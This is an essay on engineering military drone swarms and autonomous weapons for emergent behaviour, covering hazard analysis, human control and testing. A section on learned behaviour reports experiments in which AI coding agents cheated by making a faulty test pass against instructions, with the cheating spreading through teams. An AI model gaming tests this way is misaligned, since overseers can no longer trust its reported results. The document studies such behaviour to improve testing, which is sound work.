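# Designing military autonomous systems for emergent behaviour and defined boundaries

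## Autonomous weapons, emergent behaviour and the two meanings of a boundary

Military autonomous systems are machines that carry out part of a mission without a person directing each step. They include drones, uncrewed boats and ground vehicles, and increasingly swarms, which are groups of robots that coordinate through local rules and local communication, without a central controller. The behaviour that matters most, such as where a swarm goes and what it attacks, can emerge from interactions among many parts without any designer having specified it, which rarely happens with a rifle or a truck. Systems engineering, the discipline of designing large technical systems as wholes, has methods for predicting such behaviour and keeping it within limits, but people disagree about whether those methods are good enough for weapons.

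In an imaginary but plausible example, twelve drones have orders to search a valley for military vehicles before dark. Their software divides the valley into sectors. Each drone flies to the nearest free sector, broadcasts that the sector is taken, searches it and moves on. If a drone's camera detects something as warm as an engine, the drone broadcasts a request for a second look, and any drone nearby interrupts its search and flies over. *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (2026) poses an unarmed version of the same problem. A group of drones must cover as much of a bounded area as possible with as little flying as possible, while some drones fail and radio links are limited. The area is divided into sectors that do not overlap.

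No line of code on any of the twelve drones amounts to "cover the valley". Coverage comes from each machine avoiding the sectors that others have taken, and it is what the designers wanted. Now put a farmhouse with a sun-heated tin roof in the valley. One drone's camera picks up the roof, and the drone sends out its request. Three neighbours arrive with the same model of camera, register the same roof, and each send out a request of their own. A few minutes later all twelve are circling the farmhouse and most of the valley is going unsearched. Every drone ran its rules correctly, and nobody designed the crowd. (The search-and-rescue system keeps exploring and confirming apart so that sensor noise cannot derail the whole mission, so its designers evidently had trouble of this general kind in mind.)

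### Armed and unarmed systems

An autonomous weapon system is one that can choose targets and attack them by itself after somebody has switched it on, with no need for an operator to step in again. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines the term in much the same way. The search drones are not a weapon, but they would become an autonomous weapon system if they were given munitions and software that releases a munition once enough drones have confirmed a target.

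States have argued for years over how to define autonomous weapons, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a negotiating draft from the treaty's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, covered any integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts under the draft if a person has set the parameters of the target beforehand. An armed swarm ordered to attack tanks in one valley would therefore be covered, even though a commander chose both the tanks and the valley. The expert group adopted a final characterisation by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh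 Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its legal force is unsettled. In November, governments left open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The distinction between armed and unarmed systems matters less to an engineer than to a diplomat, because the drones crowd over the farmhouse in the same way whether or not they carry weapons. An unarmed swarm can still cause harm, since someone may use its reports to aim artillery. In the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*, Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, argues that militaries should also define how much risk they will tolerate from unarmed systems, because lives are at stake wherever such systems operate in a conflict.

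### Emergent behaviour, wanted and unwanted

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that arises from interactions among its parts and surroundings and is hard to predict from the parts alone. *Emergence*, an entry by Adcock, Jackson and colleagues in a standard online reference for systems engineers, gives the example of a bird's flight. Feathers, wings and beak cannot overcome gravity separately, but the whole bird can. One rough way to tell whether a behaviour is emergent is to remove the interactions and see whether it stops. If the radios in the valley are switched off, the crowd over the farmhouse never forms. Orderly coverage also disappears, because drones that receive no broadcasts will search sectors that others have already taken.

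So the same radio link produces both the behaviour the designers wanted and the behaviour they did not. This is typical, which is why trying to remove emergence is a poor design strategy. Trusilo similarly argues that in combat, a single drone's movements may become harder to predict while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable at its task, partly because an enemy finds the swarm harder to defend against. An army that insisted on predicting every drone's path would lose some of the benefit of using a swarm.

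Unwanted emergence can do far more harm than leaving a valley unsearched. Adcock and colleagues cite the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, a cascade of shutdowns that they trace to the design of the power system. The engineer Aleksandar Seizovic attributes the danger in military networks to feedback loops, because many platforms, each with its own subsystems, can interact in so many combinations that some of them amplify or suppress one another in ways nobody intended. The farmhouse case is a small loop like this, in which each request for a second look produces more requests.

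"Cannot easily be predicted" covers two different situations. Someone who had thought about hot roofs could have predicted the farmhouse crowd on paper. Other behaviour may be impossible to predict however carefully one studies the parts, though Adcock and colleagues note that engineers dispute how much of it there is. The distinction makes no practical difference to the person under the drones, but it matters a good deal to the designer, who can hope to reduce surprises of the farmhouse kind by working harder.

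### The V-model, and the test that nobody writes

Systems engineers commonly draw a project as a letter V. The left arm runs down from what the users need, through requirements for the whole system and an overall design, to the detailed design of each part. Building happens at the bottom. The right arm climbs back up through a series of tests, and each test checks the product against the step at the same height on the left. For the search drones the pairs might look like this, with imaginary numbers:

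| Step on the way down | For the search drones | Matching test on the way up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users' needs | Find enemy vehicles in the valley before dark | Soldiers use the swarm in an exercise and judge whether it helps |
| System requirements | Twelve drones cover 95% of the valley in 40 minutes | Fly all twelve and measure coverage |
| Overall design | Each drone broadcasts the sector it has taken | Fly a few together and check that no two search the same sector |
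| Detailed design | A drone turns for home at 25% battery | Run one drone's battery software on a bench |

The lower three rows are verification, which checks that a system meets its specification. The top row is validation, which checks that the specification meets the real need. A swarm can pass verification but fail validation. For example, it might cover 95% of the valley on schedule but be useless to soldiers because its cameras cannot tell a tank from a tractor.

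The V-model usefully forces anyone who writes a requirement to work out how to test it. But the tests on the right come from the statements on the left, and none of those statements mentions the crowd over the farmhouse, so no test looks for it. The coverage flight might catch it by chance, if the test range had a tin roof and the day was sunny. Once engineers have seen the crowd, they can write a requirement against it, such as no more than three drones over any one object, and test for that. This works for one behaviour at a time, and only after somebody has imagined the behaviour or run into it. A blanket requirement that the swarm never do anything unexpected would not help, because nobody could say what to measure, and no number of flights could show that the swarm met it.

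Adcock and colleagues write that some emergent behaviour stays hidden until engineers simulate or test the system, and some until the system meets an unanticipated situation in service. How much engineers find early depends on how closely their tests resemble service, and in swarm research the resemblance is often poor. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) includes a survey of 330 papers presenting new methods for controlling swarms, verifying them or assigning their tasks. Only 8% involved any outdoor experiment, and only 1% involved an outdoor experiment with more than three drones. Weapons programmes presumably do more outdoor flying than these research projects, but most of the published methods they might draw on have never been tested in wind, heat or poor radio conditions.

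Engineers use the word assurance for the planned activities and evidence meant to justify confidence that a system will meet its requirements. For dangerous systems, this work often ends in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A safety case for the search drones might name open farmland in daylight as the environment. Farmland has tin roofs, so the argument would have had a gap from the start, and a reviewer could easily miss it.

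### Two meanings of "boundary"

Discussions of autonomous weapons use the word "boundary" for two things, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

A system boundary is the line an analyst draws between a system and its environment. It is a choice about how to describe the system, so moving it doesn't affect how the search drones fly. Operating limits are the stated conditions (area, time, target type, environment) within which a system is permitted to act. The search drones, for example, are allowed to look for vehicles inside the valley until dark. Changing those limits in the software changes the drones' behaviour.

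At the farmhouse, all twelve drones stayed within their operating limits throughout. They were inside the valley, it was still light, and they were inspecting something their software classed as a possible vehicle, so an engineer who checked only for breaches of those limits would find none.

Whether the engineer finds a problem depends on the system boundary. If the boundary encloses a single drone, the other eleven are part of the environment and their requests are inputs, so the drone that flew to the farmhouse responded as its specification requires. Extending the boundary to all twelve drones reveals the crowd. Extending it to the operator reveals a more serious problem. The operator's screen shows twelve reports of a vehicle at the same spot, and the operator may well read them as independent confirmations when they are one sensor error repeated twelve times. If the operator can call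 in a strike, the people in the farmhouse are in danger, and an analysis limited to the drones would miss this.

If the system boundary is too narrow, the analyst treats interactions between platforms as outside inputs, takes them as given, and misses the emergent behaviour they produce. The operating limits will then have the same gap, because engineers can only write limits for what they have counted as the system. For example, "no more than three drones over one object" can limit a swarm but not a drone considered alone. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which an adversary made a swarm break a rule of its mission while every platform kept to its own limits. Monitors that watched single platforms missed the violation. It was deliberate, whereas the farmhouse crowd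 was an accident, but checking each platform separately would miss both.

The obvious remedy is to draw the boundary wider, which works up to a point. But every addition brings more interactions to model, and the outer additions are harder to model. Operators do not come with specifications as drones do, and an enemy who has noticed how the swarm behaves around warm objects will look for ways to exploit it. Since there is no natural place to stop, the analyst has to choose one and accept that whatever lies outside the boundary may still interact with what lies inside.

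### Meaningful human control

Once the boundary includes the operator, the operator's job must be defined. Meaningful human control requires people to keep control of, and moral responsibility for, what an autonomous system does. In the weapons debate, the phrase dates back to at least April 2013, when *Killer Robots*, by the British campaign group Article 36, urged the UK government to commit to such control "over individual attacks". Ministers had already promised that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 replied that the promise meant little until somebody spelled out what control involved, and it proposed three initial requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object has been identified as a target, and the likely effects of the attack. An operator must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who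 assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Article 36 also argued that some person will always set certain parameters for a weapon's mission, and that this is clearly not enough for meaningful control. If the group is right, a commander who fixes the valley, the hours and the target type has not yet exercised meaningful control over what happens at the farmhouse, even if the swarm keeps strictly to those limits.

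That November the group put its question to diplomats in Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013). The phrase caught on, but *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Without them, the control might apply to each attack, to the weapon system in general, or only to its critical functions. The difference matters for an armed swarm, because a commander who launches it with well-chosen limits has some control over the weapon but may never have considered the farmhouse.

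The ambiguity remains. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) accepted either "meaningful human control" or the diplomats' newer phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", arguing that the substance matters more than the term. Turkey joined the September consensus but stated, according to a United Nations transcript, that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Philosophers have tried to define meaningful human control by two conditions. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human moral reasons (tracking), and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it (tracing).

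Emergent behaviour is a problem for all of these versions, and diplomats recognise this in their drafts. The *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which commented on the draft of July 2026, singled out a ban on using these weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law of armed conflict requires. It also defended the draft's demands for predictability, traceability and testing in realistic and variable conditions. Delegations changed parts of the text before adopting it in September, but the law of war has long required attackers to have some idea of what an attack will do. A commander cannot foresee the effects of behaviour that appeared in no requirement or test. The philosopher Steven Umbrello argued in 2021 that engineers and military planners can nonetheless draw clear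 lines around emergent behaviour if they treat weapon, operators and organisation as one system. His claim depends on whether design can confine behaviour that nobody designed, a question that engineering evidence can at least partly answer.

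## How unplanned behaviour arises from interacting parts

Unplanned behaviour has several sources, some much easier to study than others. Many identical robots following simple rules can form a pattern that isn't written into any of the rules. Systems from different builders can interfere with each other once connected, and people change how they work when they come to rely on a machine. Software that learned its behaviour in training may respond to other machines in ways its developers never tested, and an enemy's systems react to one's own. The farmhouse crowd came from simple local rules, which are the best place to start because anyone can write them down and run them.

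### Local rules

*Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) analyses a swarm of small mobile robots whose lights come to flash in unison, although no controller contains an instruction to synchronise. Each robot has a clock that counts up to a threshold, at which point the robot flashes and resets its clock to zero. Every other robot then multiplies its own clock by a fixed factor greater than one, and if the result is past the threshold, that robot also resets. For example, if the threshold is 10 and the factor is 1.2, a robot whose clock is at 9 when another robot flashes jumps to 10.8 and resets, and the two flash together from then on. A robot at 5 only moves up to 6, but it will synchronise at a later flash.

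The standard model of collective movement is almost as simple. In 1995 Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel Type of Phase Transition in a System of Self-Driven Particles*, simulated particles that all move at the same constant speed on a square surface. A particle that leaves by one edge comes back in at the opposite one. At each time step every particle $i$ moves a short distance $v$ along its current heading $\theta_i$:

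$$x_i(t+1) - x_i(t) = v\cos\theta_i(t), \qquad y_i(t+1) - y_i(t) = v\sin\theta_i(t)$$

It then takes the average heading of all the particles within a radius $r$, itself included, and adds a random error:

$$\theta_i(t+1) = \langle\theta(t)\rangle_r + \Delta\theta_i$$

The average is $\arctan(\langle\sin\theta\rangle_r / \langle\cos\theta\rangle_r)$ rather than the ordinary mean, because headings wrap round at 360°. If a particle is heading 10° and its only neighbour is heading 350°, their average should be due north, but the ordinary mean is 180°, due south. The program draws the error $\Delta\theta_i$ uniformly from $-\eta/2$ to $\eta/2$ radians, so $\eta$ sets the amount of noise. A particle can miss the average by up to about 3° at $\eta = 0.1$ and 57° at $\eta = 2.0$. At the maximum, $\eta = 2\pi$, its heading is completely random.

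To measure how far the particles agree, Vicsek and colleagues used the length of the mean velocity divided by the speed $v$ of a single particle:

$$v_a = \frac{1}{Nv}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{v}_i\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of particles and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the velocity of particle $i$. Physicists call a quantity like $v_a$ an order parameter. If four drones fly north, east, south and west, their velocities cancel out and $v_a$ is 0. If two fly north and two fly east, it is about 0.71, and if all four fly north, it is 1.

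With 300 particles in a square of side 7 and noise of 2.0, the particles moved more or less at random. With noise of 0.1 in a square of side 25, where they were much more spread out, they formed small groups that each moved in its own direction. With the same low noise in a square of side 5, nearly all of them moved in one direction. Vicsek and colleagues also varied noise and density one at a time, and either lowering the noise or raising the density turned disorder into collective motion.

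How far agreement spreads probably depends on how quickly headings pass from neighbour to neighbour compared with how quickly noise scrambles them. In a sparse or noisy crowd, the scrambling is faster, so agreement never extends beyond small groups. Packing more particles into the same area gives each of them more headings to average, so individual errors tend to cancel and agreement spreads further.

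For drones that steer by their neighbours, wind, compass errors and jamming would all act as noise. Density is harder to handle than noise because it isn't part of the software. If engineers test twelve drones in a valley and a commander later sends in forty, each drone still follows the same rule, but the swarm may move as one body instead of spreading out as it did in the test.

How suddenly order breaks down also matters to a tester. Vicsek and colleagues concluded that $v_a$ falls smoothly to zero as noise approaches a critical value $\eta_c$, roughly in proportion to $(\eta_c - \eta)^{0.45}$. Later simulations of larger systems showed an abrupt change instead. Horton and Holubec (2025), in *Order-Disorder Transition and Phase Separation in Delay Vicsek Model*, found the same jump when agents react late to their neighbours. They simulated up to 131,072 agents for a million time steps.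 Near the threshold, the whole population switched repeatedly between more and less ordered states while the noise stayed constant. The change looks smooth in small systems, so a flight test with a handful of drones might suggest that order fades gradually when it would collapse suddenly in a much larger swarm.

Delaying the agents' reactions made complete disorder harder to reach, which most people would not expect. Without any delay, order disappeared at a noise level of 0.478, on a scale where 1 makes headings fully random. This threshold rose to 0.613 with a delay of one time step and to 0.677 with a delay of five. But delay also widened the range of noise in which the agents bunched into dense travelling bands with scattered stragglers between them. None of these thresholds transfers to a real swarm, which would be far smaller and whose drones have more to do than align with each other.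 Still, a delay that an engineer might treat as a minor radio fault can change the form of the whole swarm.

### What simulation reveals and what it misses

Nobody could have found these thresholds by inspecting the steering rule, so physicists had to run the model. The philosopher Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) defines a large-scale state of a system as weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation. External conditions include the starting state, everything that enters the system from outside, and every chance event.

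Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two living neighbours or more than three. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows wildly and throws off smaller patterns that glide away across the grid. The only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it (it stops after 1,103 steps). Bedau argues that even an unimaginably fast calculator would have to go through the steps, so the need to run it does not come from human limitations.

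Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, found that simple formulas, once fitted to simulation results, describe the large-scale behaviour of the Game of Life well. But even in a system this simple, a formula derived from the rules for single cells gave the wrong answer.

Engineers can simulate weakly emergent behaviour before anyone builds the swarm, but they will see it only if the simulation includes the external conditions that help produce it. A simulated valley without the farmhouse's hot tin roof will show orderly coverage every time, however faithfully the simulation reproduces the drones' software, because the crowding at the farmhouse results from the drones' rules and the hot roof together.

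Systems engineers sort emergence by how well simulation reproduces it. *Simulation-based Complex Adaptive Systems* (Mittal and Risco-Martín, 2017) gives four types, which it credits to a 2015 book that extended the work of Mark Maier, an engineer at the Aerospace Corporation. The drone examples here are hypothetical.

| Type | How well models reproduce it | For the search drones |
| --- | --- | --- |
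| Simple | Simplified models of the parts predict it | Total flying time, from battery size and weight |
| Weak | Simulation reproduces it every time, simpler models do not | Which sectors go unsearched while the drones crowd over a hot roof |
| Strong | It fits what people know of the system, but simulation reproduces it only sometimes and nobody can explain why | Drones that abandon a sector in a few runs out of a thousand |
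| Spooky | It contradicts what people know of the system, and no simulation reproduces it, even one as complex as the system | No convincing example |

Philosophers and engineers mean different things by "strong emergence". Philosophers use the term for wholes with causal powers that nothing in the parts accounts for, which Bedau calls "uncomfortably like magic". This is closer to what engineers call "spooky" emergence. The engineers' strong type is less mysterious, and Mittal and Risco-Martín note that such behaviour becomes weakly emergent once experts have understood it and added it to the model. So the boundary between behaviour that simulation reveals and behaviour that it misses depends partly on how much people know at the time.

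A simulation can also get behaviour wrong even when it has all the right inputs. Schupp and colleagues object to swarm models that leave out the robots' physical movement, since that movement may cause the unexpected behaviour. Mittal and Risco-Martín warn that when several linked simulators process events in the wrong order, they can produce emergent behaviour that comes from the simulators rather than the system being modelled.

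In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Nora Berenstain argues that needing simulation is not enough for emergence. The large-scale state must also have a description much shorter than a full list of what every part is doing. Twelve drones meet this condition if they are all circling a farmhouse, but not if their positions are unrelated. The condition is useful to engineers because they can only write requirements about behaviour they can describe.

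### Systems that nobody designed together

The twelve drones had one designer, but many weapons work inside what engineers call a system of systems. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) defines such a system by two properties. Each component can do useful work on its own, and different organisations acquire the components and keep running them for their own purposes. Maier's main military example is an air defence network, in which radars, missile batteries, fighter aircraft and command centres may come from separate programmes and even separate services. The definition does not depend on how far apart the components are or how complex each one is.

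Maier also distinguishes such systems by how much central direction they have. An air defence network is "directed", because a chain of command builds and runs it for a common purpose. The Internet depends much more on voluntary cooperation. Maier argues that many projects run into trouble because developers overestimate their control over the components. They can usually control the interfaces, meaning the messages that pass between components and the standards for reading them. Maier sees both the greatest leverage and the greatest dangers in these interfaces.

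Cummings (2015), in *Identifying and quantifying emergent behavior through system of systems modeling and simulation*, notes that the US Department of Defense builds many weapons as systems of systems, and that cost and the environment may rule out testing every configuration. If each of ten components can be either connected or missing, there are 1,024 configurations, not counting different software versions. Configurations with missing parts are not unusual in war. Maier points out that air defences are meant to fall back suddenly to less connected forms, down to a gunner with binoculars.

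In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, one US Patriot battery was working in such a reduced form. Patriot is an air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. On 23 March the battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

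In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world, not only those Iraq might have, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The battery then sent an electronic query to the jet's identification equipment and got no answer, probably because the equipment had lost power. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode. Its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognising generic threats and covered little about false alarms.

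A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the war and reported in 2005. It found that the identification equipment had performed poorly and that the air defence systems shared much less information than people assumed. It also criticised how crews operated Patriot. The process was largely automatic, and the crews had learned to trust the software, which made sense against a heavy missile attack but not when many friendly aircraft were overhead.

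Narrower criteria, a working transponder or a data link might each have saved the Tornado. The classification software could well have passed a test against its specification, because the descending jet fit the criteria. There is some reason to call this a set of ordinary faults rather than emergence, since the task force noted that the identification equipment had already performed badly in training exercises, so at least one of the faults was visible beforehand. But the faults were dangerous mainly in combination, and no single office was responsible for the combination.

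The crew's reliance on the software was part of the interaction. Crews who have learned that the software is usually right will take its classification as their main evidence, which makes the human decision to fire a much weaker second check on that classification than the designers assumed.

### Behaviour learned in training

People wrote Patriot's criteria themselves, even if they wrote them badly. For a learned policy, which maps what a machine senses to what it does, developers instead define a score, and training finds behaviour that scores well. Mittal and Risco-Martín describe an early case from robot soccer. An evolutionary algorithm combined basic actions such as turning, running and kicking, and its developers scored only the overall play. The score did not reward following the ball or kicking it in the right direction. The resulting team, Darwin United, still outranked half of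 the specialised, hand-programmed teams.

A learned policy is harder to interpret than a list of rules, and what it does may depend on what other agents are doing. Some of the most detailed recent evidence of such dependence comes from AI agents that write software, not from weapons. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, using six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with visible tests, one of which was faulty and rejected every correct solution. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified, so an agent that made the faulty test pass had cheated.

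Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of each teammate's code, labelled as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. A further experiment traced the increase to a line in the teams' instructions that counted any code passing the visible tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

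Catching the cheats was of limited help. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the other agents still saw the rejected code in the record, and 59 of 172 cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

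This resembles the Vicsek model, since the agents' instructions and trained weights stayed the same throughout and only their surroundings changed. Crowding alone had almost no effect, as only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 with an empty record. Imitation does not explain all of the spread either, because 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test and nobody cheat.

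The results also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Outside the laboratory, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case where unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a swarm of agents, though how strongly is not yet clear.

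A drone that steers by camera cannot do anything equivalent to reading a teammate's code, so these percentages can't be used to predict how an armed swarm would behave. They are more useful as a lesson about testing, because an evaluator who examined the agents one at a time would have recorded a cheating rate of 7% and had no reason to expect 94%. Language models have also begun to appear in research on military swarms, including the surveillance swarm that Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues simulated.

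### An opponent's machines

Military systems also interact with enemy systems, whose rules their designers cannot read. For example, two countries might patrol a shared border with drones. One side's software keeps two more drones in the air than it detects across the border, and the other side's software matches the number it detects. Each rule looks cautious, and each would pass a test against an opponent whose numbers stay steady. Together, they add two drones per side in every cycle until one side runs out of drones. An engineer with both programs could work this out on paper in five minutes, but in practice neither side has the other's program, so each simulates its opponent from guesses.

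Opponents may also look for such rules. Maier observed that the Internet relied on "good intentions" among its machines, which left it vulnerable to any that misbehaved, whether by accident or deliberately. The search drones are vulnerable in the same way because they act on one another's broadcasts without checking them. An opponent can choose where the drones gather by faking a request for a second look or setting out a few sheets of hot tin. Thousands of simulations of ordinary weather and terrain are then a poor guide to how the swarm will perform, because the opponent is selecting the conditions in which it does worst.

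### Predictable drones or a predictable swarm

If nobody can foresee everything a swarm will do, someone has to decide which parts of its behaviour must be foreseeable. Trusilo notes that a swarm can become more reliable while its individual drones become less predictable. In an article for the Lieber Institute, he argues that reliability and predictability are both matters of degree and depend on the level at which one assesses the system. His example is the Hunter 2-S, a swarm of coordinating drones made by Halcon. In his view, a critic who wants every drone to be explainable and a supporter who points to the swarm's results can both be right, because they are judging different levels.

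In the Vicsek model, when noise is low and density is high, one can predict with confidence that nearly all the particles will move together, but not which way they will go, because the common direction arises by chance. A test report could therefore be correct in stating that a swarm reliably forms up and moves as one, yet be of little use to people living nearby, who need to know whether the swarm will move toward them.

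Swarm-level reliability also depends on the drones making errors independently. Suppose that each of three drones has a 70% chance of recognising a tank. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one recognises it is $1 - 0.3^3$, or 97.3%, and nobody needs to know in advance which one it will be. The drones at the farmhouse had identical cameras, so their errors were not independent.

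Asking whether a weapon is reliable may be too general. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* recommends asking whether a system is reliable for a particular task in the hands of a particular user. For an armed swarm, this suggests that the right level at which to judge reliability depends on what could go wrong. Whoever manages the airspace needs to know each drone's path well enough to keep helicopters clear of it. An officer who wants a valley searched before dark needs to know only the coverage of the whole swarm. For a strike, the commander must be able to foresee what the munitions will hit, even if nobody can say which drone will release them, because the law of war is concerned with the effects of an attack. Even if a swarm picks the right target 95 times in 100, the commander cannot tell from that rate whether the next target will be a farmhouse.

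## Predicting emergent behaviour before a system is fielded

A commander can foresee what an armed swarm will hit only if engineers have already found the ways it can go wrong. Tests derived from written requirements will miss many of these, so engineers have developed methods that deliberately look for bad behaviour, some of which work before anyone has built a drone. System-Theoretic Process Analysis starts from a diagram of who and what controls the system. AERoS is a procedure for turning a swarm's hazards into measurable limits and gathering evidence that the swarm keeps to them. Corroborative verification compares a mathematical model of a swarm with simulations and real robots.

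### Accidents in which nothing fails

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an incident in which a Navy aircraft fired a live missile at another aircraft, although no component had failed. Some aircraft were ferrying missiles when one pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a better-placed live missile instead. Programmers had written the software to make such substitutions, but apparently nobody knew about this feature.

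Engineers using older hazard analysis methods look for failures. In failure modes and effects analysis, they list the ways each component can break and work out the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. With either method, they can give each failure a probability and combine the probabilities into a figure for the whole system. This calculation is valid if components behave the same way together as they do alone and don't affect one another through feedback loops. Neither condition holds for the drones that crowded over the farmhouse.

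System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method from the engineer Nancy Leveson's group at MIT, treats safety as an emergent property. On this view, a system stays safe as long as its controls enforce constraints on its parts and their interactions, and an accident means that those controls were inadequate, whether or not anything broke.

Analysts begin by agreeing on the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or a failed mission. From these they derive hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. A chemical plant's designers cannot control the wind that carries gas towards a town, so their hazard is the release of the gas. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than seven to ten hazards, without mentioning components in any of them. An analyst who writes "radio failure" tends to overlook other routes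 to the same accident. Analysts then invert each hazard to get a constraint that the system must satisfy.

The next step is to draw the control structure. Controllers, whether people or software, sit above the things they control, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. Every controller has a process model, which represents the current state of whatever it controls, and many accidents start when that model is wrong. A command arrow shows only that a controller can send a command, not that the command will arrive or that anyone will obey it.

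Analysts then check each command for four ways it could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give the command, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for too long or stop it too soon. Leveson and Thomas describe these four categories as provably complete. Every entry must state the context in which the command is unsafe, because engineers would never have included a command that was always dangerous.

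Finally, the analysts work out what could cause each unsafe command and what could prevent a safe command from being carried out correctly. From this they develop requirements and design changes, each of which they can trace back through a scenario and a hazard to one of the original losses.

### "Hold fire" over a failing link

Suppose the twelve search drones now carry munitions, and the swarm's software releases a munition when four drones have confirmed a target. The operator can send "hold fire" by radio, and drones that receive the order pass it on to their neighbours. Hills keep interrupting the link.

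The losses are the death of civilians or friendly soldiers and the failure of the mission. Two example hazards are that the swarm attacks something other than an enemy vehicle (H-1) and that it lets an enemy vehicle through (H-2). In the control structure, the commander directs the operator, the operator directs the drones, and the drones control their munitions. Feedback goes back up the chain as positions, camera images, target reports and acknowledgements of orders.

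| How "hold fire" can be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | The operator does not send it when the drones have taken a farmhouse for a vehicle | H-1 |
| Given | The operator sends it while an enemy vehicle is closing on friendly troops | H-2 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The operator sends it after a drone has released its munition | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The hold lapses after a minute, while the drones are still over the farmhouse | H-1 |

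The last row applies only to commands that have a duration. An analyst filling it in has to find out whether "hold fire" is a single message or a state the drones remain in, and what ends that state, although the designers may not have decided either point.

The analyst considers the failing link when looking for causes. *System-Theoretic Requirements Definition for Human Interactions on Future Rotary-Wing Aircraft*, by Yoo, Kopeikin and colleagues, looks for causes in four parts of the control loop, and its scheme fits the drones well. First, the operator may make a bad decision, for instance by reading twelve reports of one hot roof as twelve confirmations. Second, feedback may be inadequate, as when the link drops and the screen keeps showing an old image. Third, the order may never reach the intended machine. In the helicopter study, a remote pilot's command is lost for lack of bandwidth,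 or the pilot sends it to the wrong aircraft. Fourth, the machine may receive the order and do something else. The study describes software that overrules the pilot to avoid another aircraft, but that aircraft could be a false signal planted by an enemy.

A less obvious problem can arise when the link fails only partly. If the hills block the order to three of the twelve drones, the other nine stop attacking. But the swarm also has a rule, sensible for a search, that a drone takes over the task of any neighbour that drops out. The three drones that missed the order detect nine idle neighbours, class them as lost and take over their targets. The order has therefore left the whole attack to the only drones that the operator cannot reach, even though every drone followed its rules.

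Once analysts have found this scenario, they can write requirements to prevent it. One could have a drone on hold broadcast that it is holding, so that its neighbours do not count it as lost. Another could forbid a drone to release a munition unless it has heard from the operator in the past ten seconds. The second requirement makes H-1 less likely but H-2 more likely, because an enemy with a jammer could stop the swarm from releasing munitions.

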